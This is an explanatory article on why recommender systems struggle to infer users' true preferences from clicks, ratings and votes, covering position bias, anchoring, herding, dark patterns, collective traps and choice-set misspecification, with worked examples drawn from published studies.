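# Why it is hard to learn what users of recommender systems really want

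## What are true preferences, and how do recommender systems try to learn them?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as posts, videos, songs or products, for a particular user. Social media feeds, news aggregators, streaming services and online shops all use one. Unlike a search engine, a recommender usually works without a query, so it can show users things they would not know to search for, such as a news event they have not heard of. Without a query, the operator has to estimate what each user would want to see, mainly from records of what users clicked, how long they watched, and what they upvoted or rated.

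Three parties have a stake in how good that estimate is. The user gets items worth their time, including some they would never have looked for. The platform's gain depends on its business. A subscription service needs people to renew, a shop needs sales, a service funded by advertising needs users' attention to sell to advertisers, and a public broadcaster may not be trying to make money. The content creator gains an audience and often an income. Here, "content creator" means anyone who supplies items and benefits when the system recommends them, including sellers and publishers.

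These interests only partly overlap. Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) point out in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* that creators necessarily compete for users' attention, and that an item only slightly less relevant than its neighbour can get disproportionately less attention because it appears lower on the page.

### Preferences, and the choices that reveal them

In economics, a preference is a ranking of options, such as a documentary above a comedy. If a person can rank all the options without cycles (such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A), a utility function can represent the ranking by giving each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options. Only the order of the numbers matters for describing one person's choices, so scores of 3, 2 and 1 carry the same information as scores of 100, 7 and 0.

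There are two obvious ways to learn a person's ranking. Asking the person yields a stated preference, while inferring the ranking from the person's choices yields a revealed preference. The American economist Paul Samuelson proposed the second method in 1938, when the theory of consumer demand rested on utilities that nobody could measure with any certainty. In his theory, if a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, the first is revealed preferred to the second.

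Suppose a viewer chooses a documentary over a comedy on Monday, and the comedy over a football match on Tuesday. These choices imply that she ranks the documentary first, the comedy second and the match third, so if she is offered the documentary or the match on Wednesday, she should pick the documentary. If she picks the match instead, her choices form a loop and no fixed ranking fits all three. Sydney Afriat showed in 1967 that any finite record of purchases that passes a suitable test for loops can be described as the choices of someone maximising a utility function.

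We can conclude from her choice that the documentary was better for her only if she knew what was on offer and roughly what each programme contained. She must also have been free to choose, from options that included what she wanted. Her choice must have served her own ends rather than a habit she would like to be rid of, and her ranking must not have changed between Monday and Wednesday. The test for loops checks only whether choices are consistent with each other, so someone who opens the same app every night and regrets it every morning can still pass.

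A user's "true preference" is what they would want if they were informed, free to choose and able to act on reflection. People disagree about whether everyone already has such a preference that others could discover.

Unlike Samuelson's shopper, a feed user chooses from options selected by the same platform that interprets the choice, and the platform rarely knows which options the user noticed before scrolling on.

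### What platforms record

Engineers distinguish implicit from explicit feedback. Implicit feedback is a by-product of ordinary use, such as clicks, purchases, watch time and dwell time (how long a person spends on an item before moving on). Explicit feedback is something the user does to express an opinion, such as upvoting, giving a star rating or answering a survey.

Much of this is called "engagement", which Stray and colleagues define as user behaviour that occurs in normal use of a platform and that people *think* correlates with value to the user, the platform or someone else. This includes upvotes as well as clicks, but not surveys, because they interrupt normal use.

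Platforms rely on behaviour mostly because it provides many orders of magnitude more data than surveys or paid raters can. Someone who watches forty short videos in an evening generates forty watch times, but might answer only one survey question a month. Facebook has asked users whether individual posts were worth their time, and YouTube asks for ratings of past recommendations, but both can ask only a small fraction of users.

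Few users answer surveys. A common remedy, according to Stray and colleagues, is to train a model on the answers of those who do, so that it can predict from behaviour how everyone else would have answered. The operator can then recommend items that users would probably rate well if asked. This method assumes that people who skip surveys resemble those who fill them in.

Behavioural data is abundant, but it is also hard to interpret. Dwell time on an item can vary significantly depending on whether it was the first result the person clicked. If older users read more slowly than younger ones, a system that equates dwell time with satisfaction will overestimate older users' satisfaction.

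The history of clickbait also shows that a new signal can fix one problem and introduce another. *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) recounts that early recommenders often ranked items by how likely the user was to click, which rewarded attention-grabbing titles regardless of the content. Yahoo, Facebook and others began using dwell time, which misleading headlines cannot inflate as easily. Facebook also looked at the ratio of clicks to shares, and later trained classifiers on examples that people had labelled as clickbait. The paper warns, however, that moving from clicks to time spent in the app may reduce clickbait and increase addiction.

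### From many predictions to one score

Modern systems do not bet on a single signal. They first gather a pool of candidates, from a few hundred to a few thousand items. A model then predicts, for each candidate, how likely this particular user is to take each of several actions, and the system combines the predictions into one number. On X (formerly Twitter), the only large platform to have published its ranking code in such detail, the core of the calculation is a weighted sum. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, write it as:

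S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w_K p_K

Here p₁ is the predicted probability of the first action (say, a like), w₁ is the weight the platform gives it, and so on through all K actions. Posts with higher scores appear nearer the top.

X first published weights in 2023, when a reply counted 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5. It published a new set in August 2026. Li and Gao report that the weighted sum has the same form, but the reply weight fell to 5.0. Social Media Today, citing an analysis by Business Insider reporter Truman Dickerson, puts the weight for copying a post's link at about 20, or 40 times that of a like, which means a like still counts 0.5. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post whose writer examined the code with AI's help, gives the same figures and adds a weight of −234 for reporting a post, though that number has weaker support than the rest.

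The table below applies these weights to two posts. The probabilities are invented for illustration, and X's full formula has around sixty terms.

| Predicted action | Weight | Post A, a holiday photo | Post B, a provocative claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.100 | 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.01 × 5 = 0.050 | 0.06 × 5 = 0.300 |
| Copying the link | 20 | 0.001 × 20 = 0.020 | 0.002 × 20 = 0.040 |
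| Report | −234 | 0 | 0.0002 × −234 = −0.047 |
| **Score** | | **0.170** | **0.318** |

Post B scores well above Post A, although the user is four times as likely to like Post A. The sum doesn't depend on why the user would reply, so a grateful reply counts the same as a furious one.

The weights only partly reflect what X values. They also compensate for rarity, because people report posts so seldom that a small weight would make the predicted probability of a report irrelevant. The weights multiply predicted probabilities, not the number of likes or reports a post has already received, so it is wrong to say that one report cancels 468 likes.

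Someone still has to set the weights. Li and Gao usefully distinguish forecasting how a user will react from judging how much each reaction should count, which is up to the platform. Operators can automate part of this by running experiments to find the weights that do best on some longer-term measure, but someone has to choose that measure.

Because the terms are added together, any predicted action can make up for a shortage of any other, which Li and Gao call engagement fungibility. A post that is likely to draw many one-tap reactions can therefore rank high even if hardly anyone is expected to write a considered response. Li and Gao rebuilt X's 2023 algorithm and ran it on posts from the 2024 US election. Changing the weights did little to narrow the advantage of posts linking to low-credibility sites, and sometimes widened it. The advantage did narrow under a rule that held a post back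 until the model predicted enough replies and quotes. This was a simulation, so it is better evidence about the formula than about the live feed.

It is unclear how closely the published formula matches what users of X get. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced the 2025 version of the code backwards from the finished timeline and found 13 places where it depended on models, lists or settings that X had not released. They also note that outsiders cannot confirm that X runs the code it publishes. The August 2026 release is far larger and includes the weights, but X held back the systems that use its language model, Grok, to predict whether a post breaks the rules, according to Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*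 observed of the 2023 release that platforms often change their weights, so the figures above may go out of date.

### Mechanisms, honesty and equilibrium

The platform observes users, but users and creators can also observe the platform and adjust what they do. Game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, has three terms for this.

A mechanism is a rule that turns people's reports or actions into an outcome, designed with their incentives in mind. Suppose an office sets its thermostat to the average of the temperatures its three workers ask for, and they would like 19, 21 and 23 degrees. If all three are honest, the average is 21. But the worker who likes 23 has an incentive to exaggerate, because asking for 29 would bring the average to 23.

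A mechanism is incentive-compatible when honest reporting is each participant's best strategy. The office can make its mechanism incentive-compatible by setting the temperature to the middle request instead of the average. Someone who wants the room warmer than 21 then gains nothing by asking for 29, because the middle request is still 21, and asking for less than 21 would only make the room colder. None of the three people can get a temperature they like better by misreporting their preference.

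A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no participant can gain by changing only their own strategy. It can be stable without being good for anyone in it. For example, when the whole audience at a concert is standing, anyone who sits down sees only backs, so everyone stays standing, even though they would all see just as well, and be more comfortable, if they all sat.

A recommender system is a mechanism in this sense, even if its designers didn't think of it as one. It uses clicks, ratings and creators' descriptions to order items. Someone who works out how these inputs affect the order may have reason to click, rate or describe items differently.

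### The problem as Stray and colleagues put it

The 2022 paper by Stray and colleagues connects these ideas in a short passage on social choice, the branch of economics concerned with combining many people's preferences into one decision. Each person affected by a recommender has a utility function over the possible outcomes. A social welfare function combines these utilities into a single number, and the operator picks the recommendation policy with the highest expected total. Adding utilities across people depends on their sizes as well as their order, whereas ranking one viewer's evenings depended only on their order. Any system that pools upvotes and watch time from many users to rank items for another user already does something similar, using a formula its engineers chose.

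The first difficulty is finding out what people's preferences are. Formal methods, such as repeatedly asking someone which of two options they prefer or having them play economic games, require a lot of effort from participants. Observing everyday behaviour requires no extra effort from them, but it can be misleading. The person may be uninformed, coerced or addicted. They may have lowered their expectations, like a reader who no longer looks for local news because the feed never carries any. They may also want something that isn't available, which their clicks can't reveal.

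Attempts to learn preferences can also lead people to misrepresent them to get better recommendations. The authors' main example is content creators, who usually gain by claiming that their content is relevant to as many users as possible. The authors conclude that "behavior cannot be naively interpreted as true preferences". They add that no procedure for combining preferences is neutral, because someone must still decide which outcomes people are ranking and whose preferences count.

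The passage does not estimate how common these failures are or how badly each distorts what a platform learns. No single remedy will work for all of them. A user who clicks out of ignorance or habit is not trying to mislead anyone, and better information or a well-timed question may bring the platform closer to what that person wants. Creators who overstate relevance will adapt to whatever test the platform applies, so a better test may only change how they exaggerate unless honesty also becomes more profitable.

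## What does a click or an upvote show when the user is poorly informed?

A reader who clicks on a headline is guessing that the article is worth opening, based on the title and perhaps a picture and the publisher's name. She finds out whether she guessed right only after the platform has recorded the click.

Suppose a news app shows each of two headlines 1,000 times, and we can ask every reader afterwards whether the article was worth their time.

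| | Headline A | Headline B |
|---|---|---|
| Times shown | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Clicks | 100 | 200 |
| Satisfied readers | 80 | 60 |
| Disappointed readers | 20 | 140 |

A system that ranks by clicks puts B first because B gets twice as many. But A satisfied more people and disappointed far fewer. B's headline may be deliberate clickbait or just badly worded, and the click count is the same either way. The 900 people who passed over A were also guessing, and some of them might have enjoyed the article, but the platform has no record of that.

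Buying a product is a bigger commitment than clicking on it, but the buyer still decides before using it. *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2022) points to the one-star and two-star reviews that confirmed buyers leave.

### Position on the page

People can only click on items they notice, and they mostly notice the ones near the top. In 2005, Thorsten Joachims and colleagues tracked people's eyes as they looked at pages of Google results. The participants looked mostly at the first few results, and they clicked the top one most often even when the researchers had secretly swapped it with the one below. This tendency to favor higher-ranked results is called position bias. Part of it comes from attention, and the rest seems to come from trust, because people assume that the search engine puts better results first.

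The same thing happens with social media posts. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (Glenski and Weninger, 2016) describes an experiment in which Kristina Lerman and Tad Hogg asked people to read and rate posts shown in different orders. When the most upvoted posts came first, small early differences in votes led to very different final results. A random order gave the least biased ratings, but people also saw many dull posts.

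The standard correction is to give each click a weight equal to one divided by the probability that the user saw the item. Statisticians call that probability a propensity, and the method inverse propensity weighting. Suppose 1,000 people open a page. About 900 of them notice the item at the top, and 90 click it. Only 300 notice the item in fifth place, and 60 click it. The top item wins on raw clicks, but the weights reverse the order:

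Top item: 90 ÷ 0.9 = 100

Fifth item: 60 ÷ 0.3 = 200

These are estimates of how many clicks each item would have received if all 1,000 people had seen it. The platform has to estimate the propensities first. One way is to move items between positions at random for a small share of users and measure how much the clicks change.

The method works well when attention is the only problem. If people also click the top result because they trust the ranking, dividing by the chance that they saw it does not remove the effect of that trust. The weights can also make the estimates unstable. If one person in a hundred notices an item, each click on it gets a weight of 100, even an accidental one. Adomavicius and colleagues list this high variance as a known weakness, along with the method's dependence on a good model of the propensities, which are the chances that users see each item.

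Weighting cannot help with items that the system never shows, because their propensity is zero and there are no clicks to weight. If a user has never heard of a kind of music and the system never plays it to her, her record will look the same as that of someone who dislikes it. The platform can find out whether she likes it only by playing her some.

Weighting also cannot correct for a user's false belief about an item they chose. If headlines A and B appeared in the same position, every click gets the same weight, and B still leads by two to one. Even a perfect correction would show only how many people would click on B if everyone saw it, not that most of them would be disappointed.

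### People who choose to rate

A rating given after someone has read the article or watched the film should be better evidence than a click, because by then they know what they got. But users choose which items to try, and then which of those to rate.

Suppose a horror film has an average of 4.5 stars. Nearly everyone who rated it likes horror, because people who dislike horror didn't watch it. The average is accurate for horror fans but nearly useless for predicting how much anyone else would like the film. Statisticians call the absent ratings "missing not at random", because the chance that a rating is missing depends on what it would have been. People already avoid films they expect to dislike, and a recommender adds to this bias by steering them towards films it predicts they will rate highly.

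In 2009 Benjamin Marlin and Richard Zemel compared methods that model the missing ratings with methods that ignore them. According to Adomavicius and colleagues, the methods that modelled them were consistently better, both at predicting ratings and at ranking items. A cruder approach is to count every missing rating as a mild dislike. This can improve performance, but it also favours popular items, because obscure ones have the most missing ratings.

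Inverse propensity weighting also works for ratings. It weights each rating by one divided by the probability that the system would have observed it, so a horror film's rating from someone who usually avoids horror counts for more. The platform then needs reason to think it knows why people rate what they rate, which is harder to measure than where an item appeared on the page.

### Ratings that drift towards the prediction

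Even someone who has just finished a programme may not give an independent opinion of it. Many services display a predicted rating beside each item ("we think you'd give this 4.2 stars"), and the prediction affects the rating the user gives later. Psychologists call this anchoring, the tendency of people's judgements to move towards a number they have recently seen.

*Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (Adomavicius et al., 2013) reports three laboratory experiments on whether the rating a system displays changes the rating a user gives. In two of them, people saw a system's rating for a television programme, watched the programme and rated it immediately afterwards. The researchers had changed some of the system's ratings, so they knew that any matching shift in the viewers' ratings came from the number on the screen. Across these and later experiments, raising or lowering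 the displayed rating by one star moved the average user's rating by about 0.35 stars in the same direction. The effect appeared for films, television programmes, songs and jokes. It occurred both when the researchers made up the displayed rating and when they altered a real recommender's output.

A shift of 0.35 stars is large enough to mislead the platform about its own accuracy. Suppose a viewer would have given a programme three stars, but the system predicts four. After seeing the prediction, she gives it 3.35. The system's error appears to be 0.65 stars when it was actually a full star, and the system then trains on the inflated rating.

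People may not take ratings in a laboratory seriously because no money is at stake. The researchers therefore ran experiments in which people named their own price for songs, from 0 to 99 cents, and could buy them. Raising the displayed predicted rating by one star increased what people were willing to pay by almost 20%. This happened even when they had to listen to a sample before naming a price, and even though the prediction was in stars and the price in cents.

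It isn't clear why anchoring persists when the experience is so fresh. Someone rating a film she saw last year may be unsure what she thought of it and rely on the predicted rating, but that doesn't easily explain anchoring on a joke she heard ten seconds ago. In the 2013 experiments, the effect depended on how reliable people believed the system to be, which suggests they treat the prediction partly as evidence about quality. That would be reasonable if they were choosing a programme, but it is a problem when the platform is trying to learn their own opinion.

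In *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, the same group compared ways of showing users a predicted rating. Graphical displays caused less bias than numerical ones, but none of these displays removed it. Lists of top recommendations without ratings produced no detectable bias. Hiding the predicted rating therefore seems the best precaution, although users lose information that might have helped them choose.

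### Votes that follow earlier votes

Upvotes raise a similar problem, because on most sites voters can see the score so far. A high score alone therefore doesn't show whether a comment is good or whether the first few votes happened to be favourable and later voters went along with them.

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, separated them with a randomised experiment on a social news site they did not name. Smithsonian Magazine's *Science Shows How Reddit Users Are Like Sheep* describes the design. Between December 2010 and May 2011, the researchers randomly assigned 101,281 new comments to three groups. They gave 4,049 comments one upvote as soon as they appeared, gave 1,942 one downvote, and left the other 95,290 alone. Users then cast 308,515 further votes without knowing about the experiment. Because the assignment was random, the comments in each group should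 have been equally good on average.

The false upvote made the next viewer 32% more likely to upvote the comment. By the end, the upvoted comments scored 25% higher on average than the untouched ones. They were also 30% more likely to reach a very high score, according to MIT News.

A false downvote, by contrast, led some users to add their own downvotes and others to upvote in protest, and the two reactions roughly cancelled out. Herding on upvotes also varied by subject, for reasons that are not settled. The researchers found it in politics, business, and culture and society, but detected none in economics, IT, general news or the "fun" category.

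At least part of the false upvote's effect came from changing people's opinions, not just from attracting cheerful people to the comment. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that the team could check this because it observed the same users voting many times. False upvotes and false downvotes both led more people to vote, but the team found little evidence that they drew in a different sort of voter. The proportion of upvotes did change within groups of similar users.

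Glenski and Weninger ran similar experiments on Reddit in 2013 and 2014, and their results only partly agree. Their program gave random posts and comments an upvote, a downvote or nothing, after a delay of up to an hour, and recorded the scores four days later. The experiments covered 93,019 posts and, according to the paper's table, 96,486 comments.

| Effect on average final score | One false upvote | One false downvote |
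|---|---|---|
| Comments, Muchnik and colleagues | +25% | Roughly none |
| Posts, Glenski and Weninger | +11.02% | −5.15% |
| Comments, Glenski and Weninger | No clear gain | −37.4% |

Reddit users did not correct unfair downvotes. A likely reason is that Reddit sorted comments by score, while the site in the earlier experiment sorted them by time. A downvote on Reddit lowers a comment's visible score and also moves it down the page, where fewer people see it and can correct the vote. The Reddit figures therefore combine the effects of herding and position bias. They are probably a better guide to sites that rank by votes, but the earlier experiment is better evidence that the visible score changes people's judgement.

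The Reddit averages also call for some caution, because a few comments get enormous scores and the result for upvoted comments depends on the choice of statistical test. One test found a gain, but the paper warns that this test is poorly suited to such skewed data.

Five hundred upvotes are not 500 independent opinions, because other people's votes can influence voters. Voters may not realise this. Glenski and Weninger cite a survey in which Reddit users thought this influence was small.

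### What users know and the platform doesn't

Even if every user gave an honest and independent rating, averaging the ratings could still put the worse item first. Schmit and Riquelme (2018), in *Human Interaction with Recommendation Systems*, show why with a simple model. The value of an item to a user is

V = Q + θ + ε

Q is the quality the platform wants to learn, meaning the item's general quality, such as how clean and well run a hotel is. θ (theta) is the user's private reason for liking or disliking this item, such as wanting to be near the beach. The user knows θ before choosing, but the platform never sees it. ε (epsilon) is luck, which nobody can predict. The platform publishes a score s for each item. The user treats s as the item's quality, adds θ, and picks the item with the highest total, s + θ.

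Suppose hotel A has a quality of 3.2 and hotel B a quality of 3.0. Each hotel's location is worth one extra star to half of all travellers, independently of the other hotel. We can ignore luck, and let the platform begin with the correct scores. Out of 400 travellers:

| Travellers | Like the location of | Choose | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Both hotels | A | 4.2 |
| 100 | Only A | A | 4.2 |
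| 100 | Only B | B | 4.0 |
| 100 | Neither | A | 3.2 |

Everyone made the best choice and rated it honestly, yet A's average is 3.87 and B's is 4.0. A's is lower because people who didn't care for either location chose A by default, whereas everyone who chose B particularly wanted its location.

If the platform now uses the averages as its scores, B moves to the top. The travellers who like both locations, and those who like neither, will choose B and lose 0.2 stars each. Once B is the default, its average falls until A overtakes it again. More data doesn't end this cycle. Schmit and Riquelme measure the damage as regret, the value users lose compared with always choosing the best option for them. They prove that, under fairly mild conditions, regret grows in proportion to the number of users when a platform relies on averages.

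Inverse propensity weighting doesn't solve this version of the problem. The platform would need to know how likely each traveller was to choose B, and that depends on a preference it can't see. In the example, only travellers with a taste for B's location stayed at B, so there are no ratings from other travellers to weight up.

One remedy is to assign items at random, so that private preferences don't affect who rates what. In one of the paper's simulations, with 2,000 users and 500 items, a recommender trained on random assignments did best. One trained on the choices of users who had received perfect recommendations did barely better than no recommender, so good recommendations can evidently produce poor training data. But random assignment is only practical on a small scale, since a travel site can't send people to random hotels.

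The paper also suggests replacing the question "How would you rate this hotel?" with "How did it compare with what you expected?" A traveller who likes hotel A's location and sees a score of 3.87 expects 4.87 stars. She gets 4.2, which is 0.67 less than she expected. A traveller who doesn't care about the location expects 3.87 and gets 3.2, which is also 0.67 less. From either answer, the platform can lower A's score by 0.67 to the correct value, 3.2. The private preference cancels out because it was already part of the expectation.

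With unbiased answers like these, differences in taste are useful because people with unusual preferences try items that have low scores. The platform then learns about those items without pushing anyone towards them. Regret then grows only with the logarithm of the number of users, so going from a thousand users to a million roughly doubles it.

This is a neat idea, but Schmit and Riquelme did not test the question on real people, who may not remember what they expected. The method also requires users to answer explicitly, so it can't be applied to clicks or watch time. Users in the model can also see every item, while real users see only a small selection.

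### Learning from people who ignore the advice

A platform can also learn from users' private knowledge. *Deviation-Based Learning* (Komiyama and Noda, 2021) uses the example of a navigation app that has traffic data and local drivers who know the roads. Suppose a road is empty because locals consider it dangerous. An app that uses only traffic data will recommend it, and local drivers will take another route. Because they do this knowing that the app has traffic information they lack, their choice is strong evidence that the app is wrong about the road. The app can learn this without ratings and before anyone has an accident.

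In the model, a driver chooses between two routes, and the advantage of the first over the second is

xθ + z

Here x describes the trip, which the driver and the app can both see. θ now stands for the facts about the roads, which drivers know and the app must learn. z is the current traffic, which only the app can see. The app starts with a range of possible values for θ, and an informative choice by a driver rules out some of them.

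The app learns θ much more slowly if it always recommends the route it estimates to be better. Once its estimate of θ is fairly good, drivers know that any remaining error is probably small compared with the app's information about traffic, so they follow the recommendation. A driver who would have followed whichever route the app recommended gives it no information about θ. Komiyama and Noda prove that the probability of learning anything from the next driver shrinks exponentially as the app's remaining uncertainty narrows. The app's errors then persist, and the total loss grows almost in proportion to the number of drivers.

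Their solution is to let the app send a third message, "on the fence", when the two routes look about equally good. The driver then has to use her own knowledge, and her choice shows which way the app's estimate was wrong. She can expect to lose little by choosing for herself, since the app estimates that the routes are nearly equal. With this message, the expected total loss stays below a fixed limit however many drivers use the app. In one simulation, the loss was 99% lower than when the app always named a route.

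A streaming service could borrow the idea by offering two films side by side when it can't tell which one a viewer would prefer, instead of starting one automatically. When a film starts automatically, a viewer who lets it play may be enjoying it or may just be trusting the service, and the service can't tell which from the watch time.

But the result depends on strong assumptions. Drivers in the model are rational experts who understand how the app produces its messages, and the facts about the roads are the same for all of them. Tastes in films differ, so one viewer's departure from a recommendation is weak evidence of what another would want. The platform also has to identify the experts. Komiyama and Noda reasonably suggest that a navigation app could identify local residents who drive often, learn from them, and then advise everyone else. This is harder with news or health advice, where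 a user who skips a recommended article may have more information about the subject than the recommender has, or much less.

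## What do choices show when the options are imposed, poor or missing?

Even a well-informed user can only choose from the options she has. Someone may punish her for picking the wrong one, or the product may make one option much easier than the rest. Her friends' choices may leave her with only bad options, and sometimes the thing she wants doesn't exist. Stray and colleagues mention such constraints only briefly. But the cases need to be separated, because a click means something different in each and people disagree about which of them count as coercion.

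### Threats

In the narrow sense, coercion involves a threat. The American philosopher Robert Nozick argued in 1969 that people who refuse to comply with a threat end up worse off than they would otherwise have been, while people who refuse an offer do not. A manager who cuts the shifts of staff who won't "like" the company's posts is coercing them, while one who pays a bonus for each like is making an offer. A like doesn't show that anyone enjoyed the post in either case.

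In 2019 the Chinese Communist Party launched Xuexi Qiangguo ("Study the Great Nation"), an app that gives users points for reading articles and watching videos about the party and its leader, Xi Jinping. The New York Times reported that year that many employers required workers to send in daily screenshots of their points, and that some government offices made those who fell behind write self-criticisms. Judged by watch times alone, millions of people would seem to like the videos, even if they watched only because they had to.

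Threats also prevent clicks. A woman whose partner checks her phone may avoid articles about leaving an abusive relationship, and her history will look like that of someone with no interest in the subject. The platform can't correct for the threat because it happens elsewhere.

### Pressure built into the product

A product can also push people towards a choice without threatening them. It can start the next video unless the viewer stops it, tick a box in advance, or hide the cancel button. Designs that steer people into choices they would not otherwise make are often called dark patterns.

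In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021), Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz offered almost 2,000 American adults an identity theft protection plan. When people could simply accept or decline, about 11% accepted. About 26% accepted when the screen recommended accepting and declining took an extra step. When people had to click through several more screens to decline, some with a countdown timer, about 42% accepted. The plan was the same throughout, so the difference in screens accounted for roughly 31 of those 42 percentage points.

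In the best-known official case, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sued Amazon in June 2023 over Prime, a subscription that includes faster delivery and streaming video. According to the complaint, Amazon signed people up without their informed consent and then made them go through four pages, six clicks and fifteen options to cancel. Amazon staff called the cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's epic about a long war. Business Insider had reported in 2022, based on internal documents, that cancellations fell by 14% at one point after Amazon introduced this process.

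Amazon simplified Prime's cancellation process shortly before the FTC sued. In September 2025 a judge ruled that the company had broken the law by taking customers' billing details before disclosing Prime's terms. Days later, with the trial under way, Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds, without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement ended the case before any court reached a verdict on the cancellation process. It also requires Amazon to give customers a clear button for declining Prime and an easy way to cancel.

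A service that treats renewals as a sign of satisfaction will count someone who gave up on the third cancellation page as satisfied. But it is debatable whether Amazon coerced her. She could have left without penalty if she had kept clicking, so she wasn't coerced by Nozick's definition. Someone who thinks coercion comes in degrees might say she was, if the process was exhausting enough. The FTC didn't need to settle this, because the law it relied on requires informed consent and a simple way to stop recurring charges.

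### A trap made by other users

People may also use a product because everyone around them does, even though they wish it would disappear. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested whether this happens with TikTok and Instagram. Their study involved more than 1,000 American college students in the summer of 2023, with real money at stake.

The team asked users of each app about three situations, each lasting four weeks. It first asked how much money a student would want for deactivating her own account while everyone else kept using theirs. It then asked how much she would want if the team had also offered the other participating students at her university money to deactivate. Finally, it asked whether she would pay, or need to be paid, to have all the participating students deactivate, including herself. The team told students that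 this mass deactivation would happen only if it recruited two-thirds of the students at their university.

| Average for current users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment wanted for quitting alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment wanted when other students also have an offer to quit | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to quit | $24 | $6 |
| Share who would pay for everyone to quit | 60% | 46% |

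Some press coverage gives different amounts. Donaldson (2026), in *How do social media platforms trap users in networks*, quotes $59 and $28 for TikTok, from a 2023 draft of the study.

A little algebra shows how the same person can demand money to leave and also pay to have the app shut down. Let u(1, X) be a student's wellbeing when she uses the app and a share X of other people do too. Let u(0, X) be her wellbeing when they use it and she doesn't. Her choice to stay depends on

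u(1, X) − u(0, X)

Whether she is glad that the app exists depends on

u(1, X) − u(0, 0)

where u(0, 0) is her wellbeing when nobody uses it, which we can set to zero. Bursztyn and colleagues define a product market trap as a case where the first difference is positive and the second is negative.

A TikTok user whose answers match the averages is $24 worse off using TikTok than if it didn't exist, because the second difference is −$24. The first difference is $55, so u(0, X) must be −$79. She would therefore be $79 worse off if she alone quit, so she stays. The team did not ask about the $79 directly, but it follows from the other two figures. From her opening the app every day, the platform can infer only that the first difference is positive.

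The payments in the second row of the table are surprisingly high if students mainly want to be where their friends are. This may be partly because some students would have refused the offer and friends elsewhere would have kept their accounts. Bursztyn and colleagues also suggest that some people value an app more when others are excluded from it.

Students might dislike technology companies, or hate seeing other people on their phones. To check this, the team ran the same experiment with navigation apps such as Google Maps. People valued these apps less when everyone would lose them, but the average value remained well above zero. *Product market traps in social media* (2026), the same team's policy brief on the experiment, reports why people kept using an app they wanted everyone to quit. Fear of missing out was the main reason for 40% of these TikTok users and 76% of these Instagram users.

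The evidence that the trap exists is stronger than the evidence for the exact percentages in the table. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part in a deactivation study, and those who refused probably like the apps more. The team could check this for Instagram, where 39% of those who refused said they would prefer a world without the app, compared with 57% of those who agreed. The TikTok figures are also inconsistent. 60% of users put a negative value on the app in the money questions, but only 33% said they would prefer a world without it. This may be partly because the money questions were about a month's pause on campus rather than a world without TikTok.

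Other features of the design probably made the trap look smaller than it is. Students thought the mass deactivation of Instagram had about a 45% chance of happening, and those who thought it more likely were willing to pay more for it. Even if it had happened, not everyone would have deactivated.

People who don't use the apps seem to suffer too. The policy brief reports that 83% of TikTok non-users would pay for everyone else to quit. The figure for Instagram was 56%, but that sample included only 25 non-users.

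Calling these students coerced would be an exaggeration. Their friends aren't threatening them, and most of those friends probably don't know that their own use makes leaving harder. A company comes closer to making a threat if it deliberately makes people worse off until they join. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that companies have an incentive to do this, and give the example of iPhones showing messages from Android phones in green bubbles, which marks out people without an iPhone. However, it is hard to prove that a company intended to make outsiders worse off.

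Donaldson presents the finding as evidence that people stay because leaving is worse, not because they are addicted. The experiment doesn't rule out addiction, which some students gave as their reason for staying. It shows that a trap is possible even among people with perfect self-control.

### When the system is wrong about the options

The options open to users limit what they do, which can confound any attempt to infer their preferences, as Ashton and Franklin (2022) note in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) analyses what happens when a system learns from someone's choice but is wrong about what else they could have chosen. The paper is about robots, but its mathematics applies to any system that learns this way.

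In one example, a shop sells peanuts in an expensive, flashy packet and in a cheaper, duller one that contains more. A shopper notices only the flashy packet and buys it. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

Suppose a streaming service offers films a, b and c. Film a is off the edge of the viewer's screen, so she sees only b and c, and she chooses b. The service assumes that she chose from all three films and infers that she prefers b to a.

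A common model of choice, which Freedman and colleagues also use, makes better options more likely without assuming that people always pick the best one. If r is the value of a film to the viewer, the probability that she picks b is

P(b) = exp(r_b) ÷ the sum of exp(r) for every film in the choice set

Suppose b is worth 1 to her and c is worth 0, and the service has both values. It assigns equal probability to a being worth 2, which would make it her favourite, and to a being worth 0.

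| | If a is worth 2 | If a is worth 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that she picks b from {b, c} | 73% | 73% |
| Chance that she picks b from {a, b, c} | 24% | 58% |

If the service took into account that she hadn't seen a, her choice would provide no evidence about a, and the estimated chance that a is her favourite would stay at 50%. Because the service assumes she saw all three, it lowers that chance to about 30%. After five similar evenings the chance is down to about 1%, so more data strengthens the false conclusion that a is not her favourite.

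Freedman and colleagues sort these errors by how the system's assumed options compare with the person's real ones, and by whether the best option was available to the person. They simulated each type of error with a person demonstrating routes through a small grid with patches of lava, and a robot trying to learn what the person valued. Regret here is the value lost compared with a robot that knew the real options, so it is negative if the mistake happened to help.

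| Class | Options the system assumes | Could the person choose the best option? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Too few | Yes | 0.04 |
| A2 | Too many | Yes | −0.04 |
| A3 | Some missing, some wrongly added | Yes | −0.001 |
| B2 | Too many | No | 0.228 |
| B3 | Some missing, some wrongly added | No | 2.059 |

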